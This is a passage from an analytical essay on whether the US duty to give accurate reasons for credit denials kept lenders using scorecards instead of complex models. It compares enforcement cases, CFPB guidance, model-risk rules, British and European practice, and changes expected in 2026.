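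The car lenders that the CFPB examined, by contrast, adopted models sometimes with a thousand or more inputs, without confirming that their method of selecting reasons gave accurate results. The duty to give accurate reasons evidently did little to deter them. More cautious lenders may have weighed it differently, depending on what they thought would happen if they gave an applicant the wrong reason.

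## How regulators and courts have enforced the duty

A lender's fear of giving a wrong reason should depend on how much the mistake would cost and how likely anyone is to catch it. For most of the period since 1976, neither the cost nor the likelihood seems to have been high enough to determine which model lenders chose.

### What a wrong reason can cost

Under the U.S. Code, an applicant who receives a vague or false reason has five years to sue for actual losses, capped punitive damages, costs and a reasonable attorney's fee. When a court sets punitive damages, it considers how often the lender broke the rules, whether the lender did so on purpose, how many people the violations affected and how much money the lender has. A court can also order a lender to change its practices, and a regulator that cannot get a lender to comply can refer the case to the Attorney General.

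Actual losses are hard to prove. If the lender would have refused the loan anyway, an applicant given the wrong reason loses only the chance to work on the right problem. Punitive damages in a class action are capped at $500,000, which is at most $500 each for a class of 1,000 applicants and $5 each for a class of 100,000.

The gains from a better model can easily exceed this cap. In the earlier example, boosted trees saved a lender $255,000 in defaults for every 10,000 applications. At 100,000 applications a year, the lender would save about $2.5 million, roughly five times the most it could owe one class in punitive damages. This rough example leaves out actual damages, legal fees and the possibility of many individual suits, but the cap alone would still not deter a large lender from using a better model.

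A court order could cost a lender much more. The act lets courts grant whatever relief "is necessary to enforce the requirements", so a judge might bar a lender from using a model until it could supply accurate reasons. The lender would then have to bring back its old scorecard or stop lending.

### Vague reasons in court

The best-known decision on vague reasons for denying credit is the Fifth Circuit's *Fischl v. General Motors Acceptance Corporation* (1983). In September 1980, Terry Fischl applied through a New Orleans car dealer to borrow $12,000 towards a BMW. The lender, GMAC, obtained a credit bureau report that wrongly listed one of his two current jobs as past employment and a Sears account in good standing as an inquiry.

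GMAC's credit supervisor decided that Fischl's credit history was too short and showed no monthly payments as large as the car payments would be. Fischl was paying $564.80 a month on a mortgage, but GMAC did not count debts secured by real estate. In its letter, GMAC gave one reason, "credit references are insufficient", and marked the section on outside information "disclosure inapplicable".

The trial court sided with GMAC because its reason resembled one on the Federal Reserve Board's sample checklist. The appeals court reversed, calling the reason misleading "or at best excessively vague" and noting that a GMAC employee had admitted at trial that the phrase could cover many things. Fischl could not use the phrase to improve his application, correct the bureau's errors or guard against discrimination. GMAC had explained its decision better when he telephoned, but the court held that this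 did not make up for the letter.

The court left damages to the trial judge but said that punitive damages required wanton, malicious or oppressive conduct, or reckless disregard of the law. Fischl had already found a bank that lent him the $12,000 at a lower rate, so his financial loss was probably small. Under this standard, a lender that carefully tested its explanation software and still sent out some wrong reasons would have a good defence against punitive damages.

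*Fischl* gave lenders little reason to fear complex models in particular. GMAC relied on a loan officer's judgment, and the people who refused the loan knew exactly why but explained it badly in writing. However, the court also objected that Fischl could not translate the reason into "concrete criteria", which seems stricter than what the official commentary requires. A court that took this objection seriously might not accept a bare list of four factors, whether it came from a neural network or a scorecard.

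A lender that used scorecards could still get into trouble for giving vague reasons. The Fifth Circuit cited a 1979 consent judgment in which the Justice Department got Montgomery Ward to stop giving "insufficient credit references" as a reason without saying what was insufficient about them. Montgomery Ward had described its 26 scorecards to Congress four years earlier, and it could presumably have looked up which characteristics lost an applicant the most points.

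### From encouragement to warning

For decades, the official guidance on choosing reasons for adverse action notices dealt with scorecards and loan officers. In a 2020 post on AI and these notices, the CFPB acknowledged that the two example methods in the commentary date from 1982 and that lenders might be unsure how to apply them to newer models. It also raised the questions of whether explanation methods were accurate and how to describe unfamiliar data or interactions in words an applicant would understand.

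The CFPB meant the post to encourage lenders. It stressed that they did not have to say how or why a factor counted against an applicant, and that they could write their own reasons instead of using the sample list. It also invited them to apply for special permission to test new kinds of notice. Under two of the agency's 2019 policies, a lender could get legal protection while it experimented. The CFPB had earlier given Upstart a no-action letter, which stated that the agency did not plan to act against the company over a practice the company had described. Upstart presumably did not consider the legal risk trivial, since it wanted the letter.

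Two years later, the CFPB's tone had changed. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) said that lenders must still give specific reasons even when black-box models prevent them from identifying those reasons accurately. The agency also added a notice to the top of its 2020 post, calling the post "an incomplete description" of the rules and saying that lenders may not use technology for which they cannot provide accurate reasons.

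The law did not change between the 2020 post and the 2022 circular, and the two do not really conflict. The post offered flexibility to lenders that knew the main reasons for their models' decisions, while the circular addressed lenders that did not. But a bank's lawyer would have read the post as an invitation to experiment and the circular as a warning.

A second circular, 2023-03, came out in September 2023 and appeared in the government's official journal the following April. In it, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders could not rely on the sample checklist if its reasons did not accurately describe what the model had used. The circular gives examples of reasons that would probably be too vague:

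| What counted against the person | Reason that would probably fail | What the lender should say |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's profession | "Insufficient projected income" | That the profession was the reason |
| Where a cardholder shops | "Purchasing history" or "disfavored business patronage" | The type or location of the business, or the goods bought |

The circular supports its shopping example with a 2008 complaint in which the Federal Trade Commission alleged that the card company CompuCredit had limited credit lines partly because customers used businesses such as pawn shops and night clubs. The circular cites the complaint to show that lenders do this, not as a ruling on how they must explain it.

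Neither example requires a complex model, since a scorecard could give points for profession or type of shop. But the required detail is harder to provide for a model with hundreds of overlapping inputs. Blattner and Spiess found that explanation tools agreed much more often when characteristics were grouped into broad categories, so a lender might want to report reasons at that level. This is risky under the circular, because a broad category can hide the specific factor that mattered.

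The CFPB uses circulars to tell enforcement agencies how it reads the law, but circulars impose no legal requirements of their own. These two also came too late to explain why simple models persisted in earlier decades, since a lender that kept its scorecard in 1995 could not have been reacting to a warning from 2022.

### The withdrawal of May 2025

On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents (Federal Register 2025; CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). The agency said it wanted to issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. It also said it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes require, and that lenders had no strong reason to rely on non-binding documents.

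The notice describes the withdrawal as "not necessarily final" while the agency reviews the documents, and it does not say that either circular misread the law. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC 2025) advises lawyers that the statutes, regulations and official commentary are unchanged, and that courts can still find the withdrawn reasoning persuasive. The NCLC advocates for consumers and wants the guidance to survive, but its main point is right, because Congress wrote the duty into the act in 1976 and an agency cannot repeal a statute by withdrawing its guidance.

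The rule that reasons must be accurate also remained in effect because it is in the commentary. A lender that adopted a complex model in June 2025 had the same duty as in April, but it faced a lower risk of CFPB enforcement.

The same notice withdrew the agency's four-month-old policies on no-action letters and on approvals for testing new products. Lenders lost a way to get reassurance along with the warnings, so for a cautious bank the two changes may roughly cancel out.

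Lenders' legal risk may outlast the lull in federal enforcement. An applicant who gets a false reason in December 2026 can sue until December 2031, and by then the CFPB may have different leaders and may have reissued the circulars. In the meantime, other federal agencies and the states can also enforce the act or bring related claims, as stated in the withdrawal notice.

### What examiners asked lenders to do

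The examinations the CFPB described in January 2025, four months before the withdrawal, are more informative about complex models than any of the court cases above. When car lenders had not checked their method of choosing reasons, examiners told them to test and validate it. The lenders revised their procedures and sent in reports on their validation work, which the examiners were still reviewing. The published account mentions no fine and no instruction to switch to a simpler model.

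The examiners also accepted complex models at the card companies, where they found worse outcomes for Black and Hispanic applicants. They used the lenders' own machine-learning algorithms to build alternative models and see whether the gaps could be smaller. Most of the alternatives appeared to reduce the disparities meaningfully while predicting about as well. The examiners then told the lenders to search for such alternatives themselves.

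*CFPB Highlights Fair Lending Risks in Advanced Credit Scoring Models* (2025), published by industry lawyers at the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, called the findings "the clearest directives from the CFPB" on several issues, including how lenders derive reasons from machine-learning models. The directives demanded more testing, which raises the cost of a complex model, especially for a small lender, but still allows the lender to keep using it.

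### Earnest's drop-down menu

A 2025 settlement between Massachusetts and Earnest, a student loan company, addressed allegations that the company gave rejected applicants the wrong reasons. Earnest denies all the allegations in the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*. According to that document, employees who turned someone down chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. At various times the menu left out facts that the company's models used, such as the applicant's type of degree or the default rate among borrowers from the same college. If the true reason was missing, the employee allegedly chose another one.

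Regulation B's commentary forbids this practice, which can occur even with a simple model. Earnest's first model for refinancing student loans was a scorecard, with facts and weights that people had picked by hand. The company could have avoided much of the alleged problem by adding more reasons to its menu of reasons for denial.

Earnest later used a model to generate reasons automatically, but it allegedly sometimes produced no specific reason. An employee then had to work out why the scoring model had declined the application, "without insight" into how it had reached that result. This allegation sounds more like a black-box failure, but the settlement doesn't say what kind of scoring model was involved. Its term "Artificial Intelligence Model" covers any algorithmic tool that automates lending decisions, which would include a scorecard.

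Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million, but it is impossible to say how much of this was for the notices. The state also alleged that Earnest's use of college default rates penalised Black and Hispanic applicants, that it automatically refused people without at least a green card, and that it had failed to test its models for discrimination. Earnest can still use complex models, but it must now test its models every year, keep an inventory of them and adopt policies to make their results comply with Regulation B.

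The settlement also shows that a state can enforce the federal duty. Massachusetts argued that breaking the Equal Credit Opportunity Act was an unfair practice under its own consumer protection law. State officials may therefore check a national lender's letters even when the CFPB is less active.

### Colorado and the banking agencies

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) adds a state notice duty for decisions made from 1 January 2027 in lending and several other fields. It replaces an earlier AI law that the company xAI had challenged in court. According to the National Law Review, a federal court paused enforcement of the earlier law in April 2026, and the new act drops the duties on algorithmic discrimination that were central to the lawsuit.

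If an automated system materially influences a refusal, the lender must send the applicant certain information within 30 days:

- a plain-language description of the decision and the part the system played in it
- a simple way to ask for more, including the system's name and developer and the types and sources of personal data it used
- an explanation of the applicant's rights to correct wrong data and to have a person review the decision

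Colorado's amended AI law requires banks to tell customers the types, categories and sources of the data that AI used to refuse them, and how to request and correct that data. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) describes the requirement more broadly, saying that banks will have to show customers all the data. The attorney general has until the day the law takes effect to issue more detailed rules.

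A lender can use its federal adverse action notice for this purpose if the notice also contains what Colorado requires. The act covers a scorecard run on a computer as well as a neural network, because both use personal data to compute a score. Compliance may be slightly easier for a lender that uses a scorecard, because the person who reviews a refusal must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the score, and on a scorecard these are the points. But lenders have to offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

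Colorado's penalties are also unlikely to deter lenders from using complex models. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If the attorney general thinks a lender can fix a violation, the lender normally gets 60 days to do so, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

Federal bank regulators returned to the subject in November 2026 but did not change the duty. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports a Federal Reserve warning that rent and employment records can act as proxies for unfair lending practices. This concern is about discrimination and would apply whatever formula a lender used to process the records.

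The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework for overseeing their use of AI. According to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Watchdog says OCC's AI guidance for banks fails to protect loan applicants* (2026), Better Markets, a group that campaigns for tougher financial regulation, complained that the framework ignores the risk that a model will refuse creditworthy people without a clear reason. The group also wants a guaranteed explanation for every adverse credit decision made with AI. Consumers have had a legal right to specific reasons since 1977, so the demand suggests that Better Markets does not trust lenders to honour that right or regulators to enforce it.

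### Why the record is hard to read

None of these actions was based on a finding that a model was too complex to explain. In the two older cases, the reasons the lenders gave were too vague, and at Earnest the clearest fault was a menu with missing options. The car lenders come closest, but examiners faulted them for not checking their reasons and did not show that the reasons were wrong.

One explanation is that lenders mostly comply. A lender with a scorecard and a good set of phrases can easily produce acceptable reasons, and most lenders had both for most of this period. Complex models may also have caused few violations because few lenders used them.

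Weak enforcement would produce the same record. Applicants can spot a vague reason in a letter, but a false one may look sensible. Someone with a short credit history has no cause to doubt a letter that gives this as the reason. Fischl could show that his letter was inadequate because GMAC's staff told him more over the telephone. An applicant refused credit because of a neural network's score would need access to the model, or an expert to test it, to show that the stated reason was false.

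The main legal danger of using a complex model is that the lender will give applicants plausible but false reasons for its decisions. Private lawsuits are badly suited to catching such reasons, so it is largely up to examiners and state investigators to find them. The car lenders evidently either did not expect to be caught or did not realise there was a problem.

The third possibility is that the duty deterred lenders from using complex models so effectively that no cases arose. A bank whose lawyers rejected a neural network in 1998 would never have sent an applicant a false reason from it, so no one could have sued over one. FICO set aside its complex home-equity model as impractical, which shows that such avoidance can happen, though the law was only one possible motive.

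I would expect some of all three, in proportions that differ between lenders.

 

The size of the penalties suggests that they do little to deter large lenders. A small bank might be deterred more, since one lawsuit or demanding examination could cost it more than better predictions would ever save. Records of the models that lenders considered and dropped would help to show how strong the deterrent is, but lenders rarely publish them. The models chosen by lenders that do not have to give reasons are easier to study.

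## Comparisons and rival explanations

A bank that blocks a suspicious card purchase usually does not have to tell the cardholder why, because Regulation B's definition of adverse action excludes most refusals to authorise a single transaction. If the duty to give reasons kept banks using scorecards for lending, they should have been freer to use complex models to detect fraud. They began doing so in 1992, while lenders were still using scorecards to grant credit.

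### Neural networks against card fraud

That year HNC Software introduced Falcon, a neural network that checks card transactions as they happen. Machine Learning Times reports that almost 1% of card transactions were fraudulent at the time, and that a small group of banks pooled their data to help train the system. In August 1998, MasterCard was planning a similar service for its member banks that would combine data on cardholders, merchants and locations, according to *HNC Software and MasterCard to Use Neural Network Technology for Fraud Detection* (1998).

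These banks evidently had no general objection to models they could not understand, and they had a supplier that could build them and computers that could run them. But fraud detection differs from lending in other ways that make a neural network more attractive.

| | Blocking a card purchase | Granting a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Many purchases on each card, pooled across banks | One application and a credit file |
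| Time to decide | Seconds | Minutes to days |
| When the bank learns the outcome | Often within weeks, when the cardholder disputes a charge | Up to two years later for a 24-month loan |
| Result of a false alarm | A declined purchase, often put right by a phone call | No loan |
| Who reads the reasons | The bank's investigators | The applicant |

The speed of feedback may matter most. A bank finds out quickly when its fraud model starts to fail and can retrain it, but it may make bad loans for many months before it is sure that its lending model is failing. Any of these differences could have favoured neural networks in fraud detection even if the law had required banks to explain every blocked purchase.

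Falcon also gave reasons. FICO's *Explainable AI in Fraud Detection* describes a tool called Reason Reporter, for which the company filed a patent in 1996. It works in three steps:

1. During training, it sorts the values of each input into bins and records the typical scores of past transactions in each bin.
2. When a new transaction arrives, it finds the right bin for each input.
3. It names the inputs whose bins have typical scores closest to the new transaction's score.

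Suppose a purchase gets a fraud score of 900. Past purchases of about the same amount had an average score of 700, while those at the same time of day had an average score of 150. The tool would list the amount as a reason for the score, but not the time of day.

HNC was producing reasons from a neural network, Falcon, two decades before SHAP. Fair Isaac did not own the method until it bought HNC, about ten years after Falcon's launch. The method would also have been risky for adverse action notices, because a refused applicant, unlike a fraud investigator, cannot look at the account and discard a poor reason. If the network reacted only to purchases abroad, and most large purchases were made abroad, large purchases would typically score high. The tool could then give the amount as a reason even though the network had ignored it.

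FICO later compared the tool with LIME on a sample of high-scoring cases. The two gave the same three reasons in 11% of cases and agreed on two of the three in 53%. In one case LIME gave the rate of declined PINs as a reason, although no PINs had been declined. FICO was judging its own product, but its finding is consistent with LIME's poor results in the FinRegLab tests.

### British lenders without the duty

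Britain is a closer comparison because lenders there did the same job as American lenders. In the 1990s they had no equivalent of the American duty to give reasons, but they also used scorecards.

Kelly's doctoral thesis, *Tackling change and uncertainty in credit scoring* (1998), used data from the bank Abbey National and describes how British lenders built their models. They typically used linear or logistic regression and rounded the results into points. Kelly says that lenders did not favour neural networks because they could not write them as scorecards. They wanted points that staff could interpret, and they considered it essential to check the finished card manually, for example to catch a characteristic with so many more points than the rest that it would effectively decide applications alone.

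Henley (1995), in *Statistical aspects of credit scoring*, found similar concerns at the mail-order company Littlewoods. Developers might have to justify each characteristic "on business grounds", and they tried to avoid what Henley calls inversions, such as giving more points to people without a bank account than to people with one. Henley also mentions that a lender might have to defend a model in court, so the law had some relevance. But most of these reasons for wanting a readable model were unrelated to letters to applicants.

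Littlewoods used a decision tree that combined several facts, and Henley added the tree's result to the scorecards as another characteristic. This let a simple sum capture some combinations of facts as well as their separate effects. FICO now does something similar when it adds a combined characteristic to a scorecard.

British lenders also had little evidence that more complex models would predict much better. Henley compared linear and logistic regression with decision trees and several other methods and found that the choice made little difference. The methods Henley lists did not include neural networks. Henley used 15,728 people to build the models and 4,132 to test them. Littlewoods had given credit to everyone in the sample, including people it would normally have refused, and tracked them for a year, so the comparison avoided the usual problem of knowing outcomes only for accepted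 applicants.

Kelly reviews other studies, including some that did test neural networks, and reports the same pattern. One explanation is that good and bad borrowers often look alike in the available data, so no method can separate them well. Another is the flat maximum effect, in which a wide range of weights in a linear model produces almost equally good predictions. If late payments and high card balances usually occur together, moving some points from one to the other hardly changes who passes.

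The British evidence shows that lenders could settle on scorecards without the American duty. It does not rule out an effect in the United States, because the two markets were connected. American firms sold scoring systems abroad, and British researchers read American work. For example, Kelly's section on legal issues cites Hsia's 1978 article on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. If the duty discouraged American suppliers from developing complex models, British lenders might have had fewer of them to buy. That seems unlikely to fully explain why British lenders used scorecards, since a bank the size of Abbey National could have built its own complex models, and Fair Isaac had been selling scorecards since 1958.

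The two theses are also less independent than they look, because Hand supervised both, and he later argued that complex methods lose their advantage in practice. But their descriptions of what British lenders did are harder to dismiss than their opinions about accuracy, because Littlewoods and Abbey National supplied data and took an interest in the work.

Neither card fraud detection nor British lending was subject to a duty to give reasons, yet fraud detection used neural networks and British lenders used scorecards. The British case deserves more weight because its law differs from that of US lending but its task is roughly the same, whereas in card fraud both differ.

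### Europe's later right to an explanation

There is less evidence on lenders in continental Europe. The 2003 comparison by Baesens and colleagues used records from Benelux lenders, but its accuracy figures do not show which models those lenders used. By then, a 1995 European directive had given people a right to learn the logic behind automated decisions about them, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) strengthened such rights from 2018.

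Two recent judgments by the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) extended these rights in credit scoring. The first, in 2023, concerned SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau. According to Mondaq's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a credit score counts as an automated decision if a company "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract.

The second was the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment found her credit inadequate. But Dun & Bradstreet later gave her a score and other information suggesting that her credit was very good. It also told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", which did not explain the refusal.

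An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought the claimant should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. This would be close to giving her a scorecard with her own answers marked on it. The CJEU held that she had a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied, but it did not adopt the expert's list as a general minimum. Neither a complex formula alone nor a detailed description of every step would be enough.

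The CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025) suggests that a company could adequately explain a result by saying how far different personal data would have changed it. If the company claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose.

Under the European right to an explanation, the person must be able to understand how the company used the data, whereas an American lender can comply by naming four factors. But the European right covers only automated decisions, while the American duty also applies when a loan officer refuses an application. Neither law requires a simple model. A company could tell a refused applicant that an income €200 a month higher would have changed the result, whether the score came from a points table or a neural network.

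The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive entitles consumers to a clear explanation of an automated credit assessment. In *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law*, Górski (2026) considers the directive more important for lenders than the AI Act's right to an explanation, which applies only where other EU law does not already provide one. Górski also cites research in which financial institutions often chose simple algorithms because their own staff found them easier to work with, a motive that would remain without any of these laws.

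### SCHUFA's twelve criteria

SCHUFA has since moved towards a simpler score. PwC Legal reports that the bureau cut its data attributes from about 250 to 12 when it replaced a model introduced in 2016. The new score is the sum of the points for each criterion, up to 999 (BIIA). Fiedler reports in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* (2026) that consumers can calculate it themselves.

SCHUFA's change is the best recent example of pressure for explanations leading to a simpler model. The CJEU judgments may have contributed to the change, but they cannot have started it. According to BIIA, SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, began making the bureau's procedures more transparent soon after she took office about five years earlier, and consumer advocates had already been criticising the bureau for a long time. A model with 250 attributes also need not make the reasons for a score hard to find, since even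 a very long scorecard is still a sum.

*Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), published by the federation of German consumer organisations (vzbv), examines continuing complaints about how transparent and understandable SCHUFA's new score is. In another paper, the vzbv asks for a law requiring companies to tell people they refuse about the score, who calculated it and what part it played in the decision. Without that information, people may be able to add up their own score and still not know whether it caused a refusal.

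### Bank rules on model risk

American banks have had another reason to prefer simple models. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance on model risk, the danger that a bank will lose money by relying on a faulty or misused model. Bankers know it as SR 11-7, its Federal Reserve number. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017.

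A bank is supposed to have people with enough expertise and independence check each important model, including its assumptions and results. They can check a scorecard by reading every line. For a neural network they need more tests, more documentation and more specialised staff, and the bank must pay for these even if it never refuses an applicant.

But SR 11-7 came 35 years after Congress enacted the duty to give reasons, and the OCC issued its guidance on examining credit-scoring models in 1997. Both came too late to explain the use of scorecards in the 1980s, though they could have prolonged it.

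Nonbank lenders help to separate bank supervision from the duty, because they must give reasons but are not directly subject to the guidance.

| Lender and use | Duty to give reasons | US guidance on model risk | Models used |
|---|---|---|---|
| US banks, card fraud, 1990s | Usually not | Not yet | Neural networks |
| British lenders, credit, 1990s | No | No | Mostly scorecards |
| US nonbank online lenders, credit, 2020s | Yes | Not directly | Often complex models |
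| Large US banks, credit, 2020s | Yes | Yes | Both kinds |

Legal differences between lenders don't predict which ones use complex models. Nonbank online lenders have been among the main users, as expected if bank supervision discourages such models, but so have the largest banks, which the supervisory guidance affects most. Online lenders also tend to be newer, with no old scorecard to replace, which may explain their use of complex models. Supervision can also reach them indirectly, because a bank that uses a company such as Upstart is expected to check the company's model.

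The agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026 with SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It still treats complexity as a source of risk and recommends more rigorous testing for complex models. However, it sets no enforceable standards, and the agencies promise not to criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice. They expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

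One passage could help banks that want complex models, because it acknowledges that a theoretical review may not suit every model and that a bank might find it more practical to use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. A bank that uses a vendor's model may not receive the underlying code but should still learn how the model works and monitor its results.

The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) withdrew the 1997 credit-scoring guidance on the same day. The new guidance applies to conventional machine-learning models such as boosted trees, but neither agency's document covers generative AI. The OCC also said the agencies planned to seek public comment on banks' use of AI, so lenders could reasonably expect further changes.

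### The end of disparate impact in Regulation B

A complex model can increase the risk of a discrimination claim. It might combine facts that look harmless separately into a close substitute for race, and the more facts it uses, the more the lender has to test. Under disparate impact rules, the lender could be liable even without intending to discriminate.

Girouard reports that large banks were reluctant to lend before they knew whether a model was biased, which suggests that the risk deterred some of them. But complexity can also help a lender comply, as the CFPB's examiners found when they used card lenders' own algorithms to search for less discriminatory models. Comparing the US with Britain cannot isolate the effect of the US ban on discrimination, because British law banned it too. The credit-scoring researcher Thomas notes that other countries prohibit lenders from using similar,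 though not identical, lists of characteristics.

On 22 April 2026, the CFPB published a rule removing disparate impact from Regulation B, effective 21 July. The NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* describes the change. For about 50 years, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" to apply to credit. It now states that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not provide for one. A lender still breaks the law if it deliberately uses a neutral fact as a stand-in for a protected characteristic. The CFPB did not change the section on adverse action notices.

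Two lawsuits challenge the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance has asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to strike it down, but has not asked the court to suspend it in the meantime. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, reports that the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community development organisations filed the second suit in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* described the litigation as ongoing at that point.

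Lenders have good reason not to treat the rule as permanent or complete. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, a law firm's advice to lenders, notes that private plaintiffs can still argue that the act itself covers disparate impact, and that courts do not have to defer to the CFPB. New York and Illinois have their own fair lending laws, and New York's financial regulator reminded lenders of this on the day the CFPB published the rule. Mortgage lenders also remain liable for disparate impact under the federal Fair Housing Act. A national lender that uses one model everywhere may therefore keep testing it for disparate impact.

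### Data, drift and the cost of switching

Simple scoring models could also have persisted for several reasons unrelated to the law, including a lack of data. Boosted trees improve little on simple models when samples are small, so a small bank could sensibly keep a simple model. This explanation works poorly for large lenders. Kelly wrote in 1998 that they rarely had too little data, and Littlewoods had nearly 4,900 bad accounts in the sample it used to build models.

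Another rival explanation is stability. Kelly showed that the characteristics used in scorecards drift over time and that the scorecards then predict less well. This supports Hand's argument about small gains, but the two are probably not independent, because Kelly worked under Hand with similar British loan records from the same period. Banks still used neural networks against fraud, where drift also occurs because criminals deliberately change their behaviour. Drift is a better explanation in lending because lenders wait much longer to learn that a model has gone wrong.

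Scorecard developers also want to correct a model before using it. In a FICO presentation, *Imposing Domain Knowledge on Algorithmic Learning*, Fahner (2013) says that machine-learning methods predict well but are designed with little attention to letting people impose what they already know, so lenders may be unable to use the resulting models for some kinds of credit scoring. The British developers who avoided inversions were imposing such knowledge without being under the American duty. A FICO white paper (2018) adds that unexplained models are hard to run on a large scale and unappealing to lenders and consumers. FICO had a commercial interest in these arguments because it sold scorecards, which Littlewoods and Abbey National did not.

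Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-backed companies that buy many American mortgages, also constrain mortgage lenders by specifying which credit scores they may supply. A lender that plans to sell its loans to them must obtain an accepted score even if its own model predicts better. FICO promotes a newer score by claiming that it predicts mortgage repayment better than VantageScore's, which suggests that suppliers value this market. But there is little direct evidence that the buyers' rules affect the form of lenders' own models. The rules could help explain why established bureau scores persist in mortgage lending, but not why scorecards persist in credit card lending or car loans, which these companies do not buy.

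The cost of replacing a score probably matters across the industry. A lender bases its cut-offs, prices and loss forecasts on the scale of its existing score. If 620 meant a 5% chance of default on the old scale and means 8% on the new one, the lender has to revise every rule that uses 620 and check that the new rules work.

Switching costs can delay the adoption of even a simpler model, as in Germany. According to SCHUFA's *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score*, about 25% of the companies that used its old industry scores have adopted the new one, including only eight of its 100 largest customers. SCHUFA expects about 50% of all customers and 25 of the top 100 to have adopted it by the end of 2026. Banks can generally switch only after notifying their supervisor and getting its approval. The new score is a sum of 12 items, so none of the delay can be due to complexity.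 The score was introduced only in March 2026, though, so slow early adoption may not last.

### What 2026 can test

Until 2026, a large American bank simultaneously faced a duty to give reasons, firm guidance on model risk, and disparate impact liability under Regulation B. If it kept a scorecard, outsiders could not tell which of these mattered. Between April and July 2026, regulators loosened the model risk guidance and disparate impact liability but left the duty to give reasons in place. What banks do next could therefore help show which of the three led them to keep scorecards.

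Lenders might have increased their use of complex models even without looser supervision, so a before-and-after count would not isolate the effect of the guidance on model risk. Nonbank lenders provide a comparison. Suppose the share of large banks using complex models to grant credit rises from 30% to 45% by 2029, while the share of nonbank lenders rises from 60% to 70%. The 5-point difference between the banks' 15-point gain and the nonbanks' 10-point gain would be a rough estimate of the effect of looser supervision, assuming that both shares would otherwise have risen by the same number of points.

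The disparate impact rule changed for both groups, so testing its effect requires a different comparison. One option is mortgage lending, where the Fair Housing Act still applies. If lenders adopted complex models faster for cards and car loans than for mortgages, the end of disparate impact in Regulation B might be the reason. Rules on scores set by the companies that buy mortgages could produce the same pattern, so researchers would have to look for a change in the adoption gap between the two markets after July 2026.

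| What lenders do over the next few years | What it would suggest | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Banks move to complex models faster than nonbanks | Supervision had held banks back, and the duty was not enough to stop them | Banks were catching up with technology nonbanks already had |
| Banks and nonbanks move at a similar pace | The duty is not a major barrier now | Better models, cheaper computing or weaker enforcement |
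| Hardly anyone moves | The duty may still hold lenders back | Drift, switching costs, small gains, or lenders waiting for the courts |

If many lenders adopted complex models while still having to give reasons, it would be hard to argue that this duty prevents them from doing so today. It would be less informative if lenders kept their scorecards, since the duty would be only one of several remaining explanations. A lack of change in the first year or two would mean even less, because a bank needs time to build a model, test it and replace the rules that depend on the old score.

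The duty has not really stayed constant either. Its text is the same, but the CFPB withdrew its circulars on algorithms in 2025, and the agency's capacity to enforce the law has been in doubt. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that a federal appeals court had blocked the administration from firing nearly two-thirds of the agency's staff. In September a judge ruled that an attempt to halt the agency's funding was unlawful, and two other judges had reached similar decisions (Berry, 2026, *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding*). A bank that expects few examinations may behave almost as if Congress had weakened the duty.

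Lenders also now have pretrained models and much better tools for finding reasons for their decisions than they had in 2011. Some pressures instead favor simpler models, including Colorado's notice requirements for 2027 and the OCC's November framework for overseeing AI. Any shift after 2026 would be evidence about lenders that can use SHAP, but only weak evidence about a bank in 1990, which might have found the same legal duty much harder to meet.

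Researchers would also need better data than the surveys now provide. Many banks already keep inventories of their models, which examiners can see. The agencies could use their planned inquiry into AI to ask each bank what type of model it used to refuse credit in early 2026. They could then repeat the question in later years and publish the totals by bank size and loan type.
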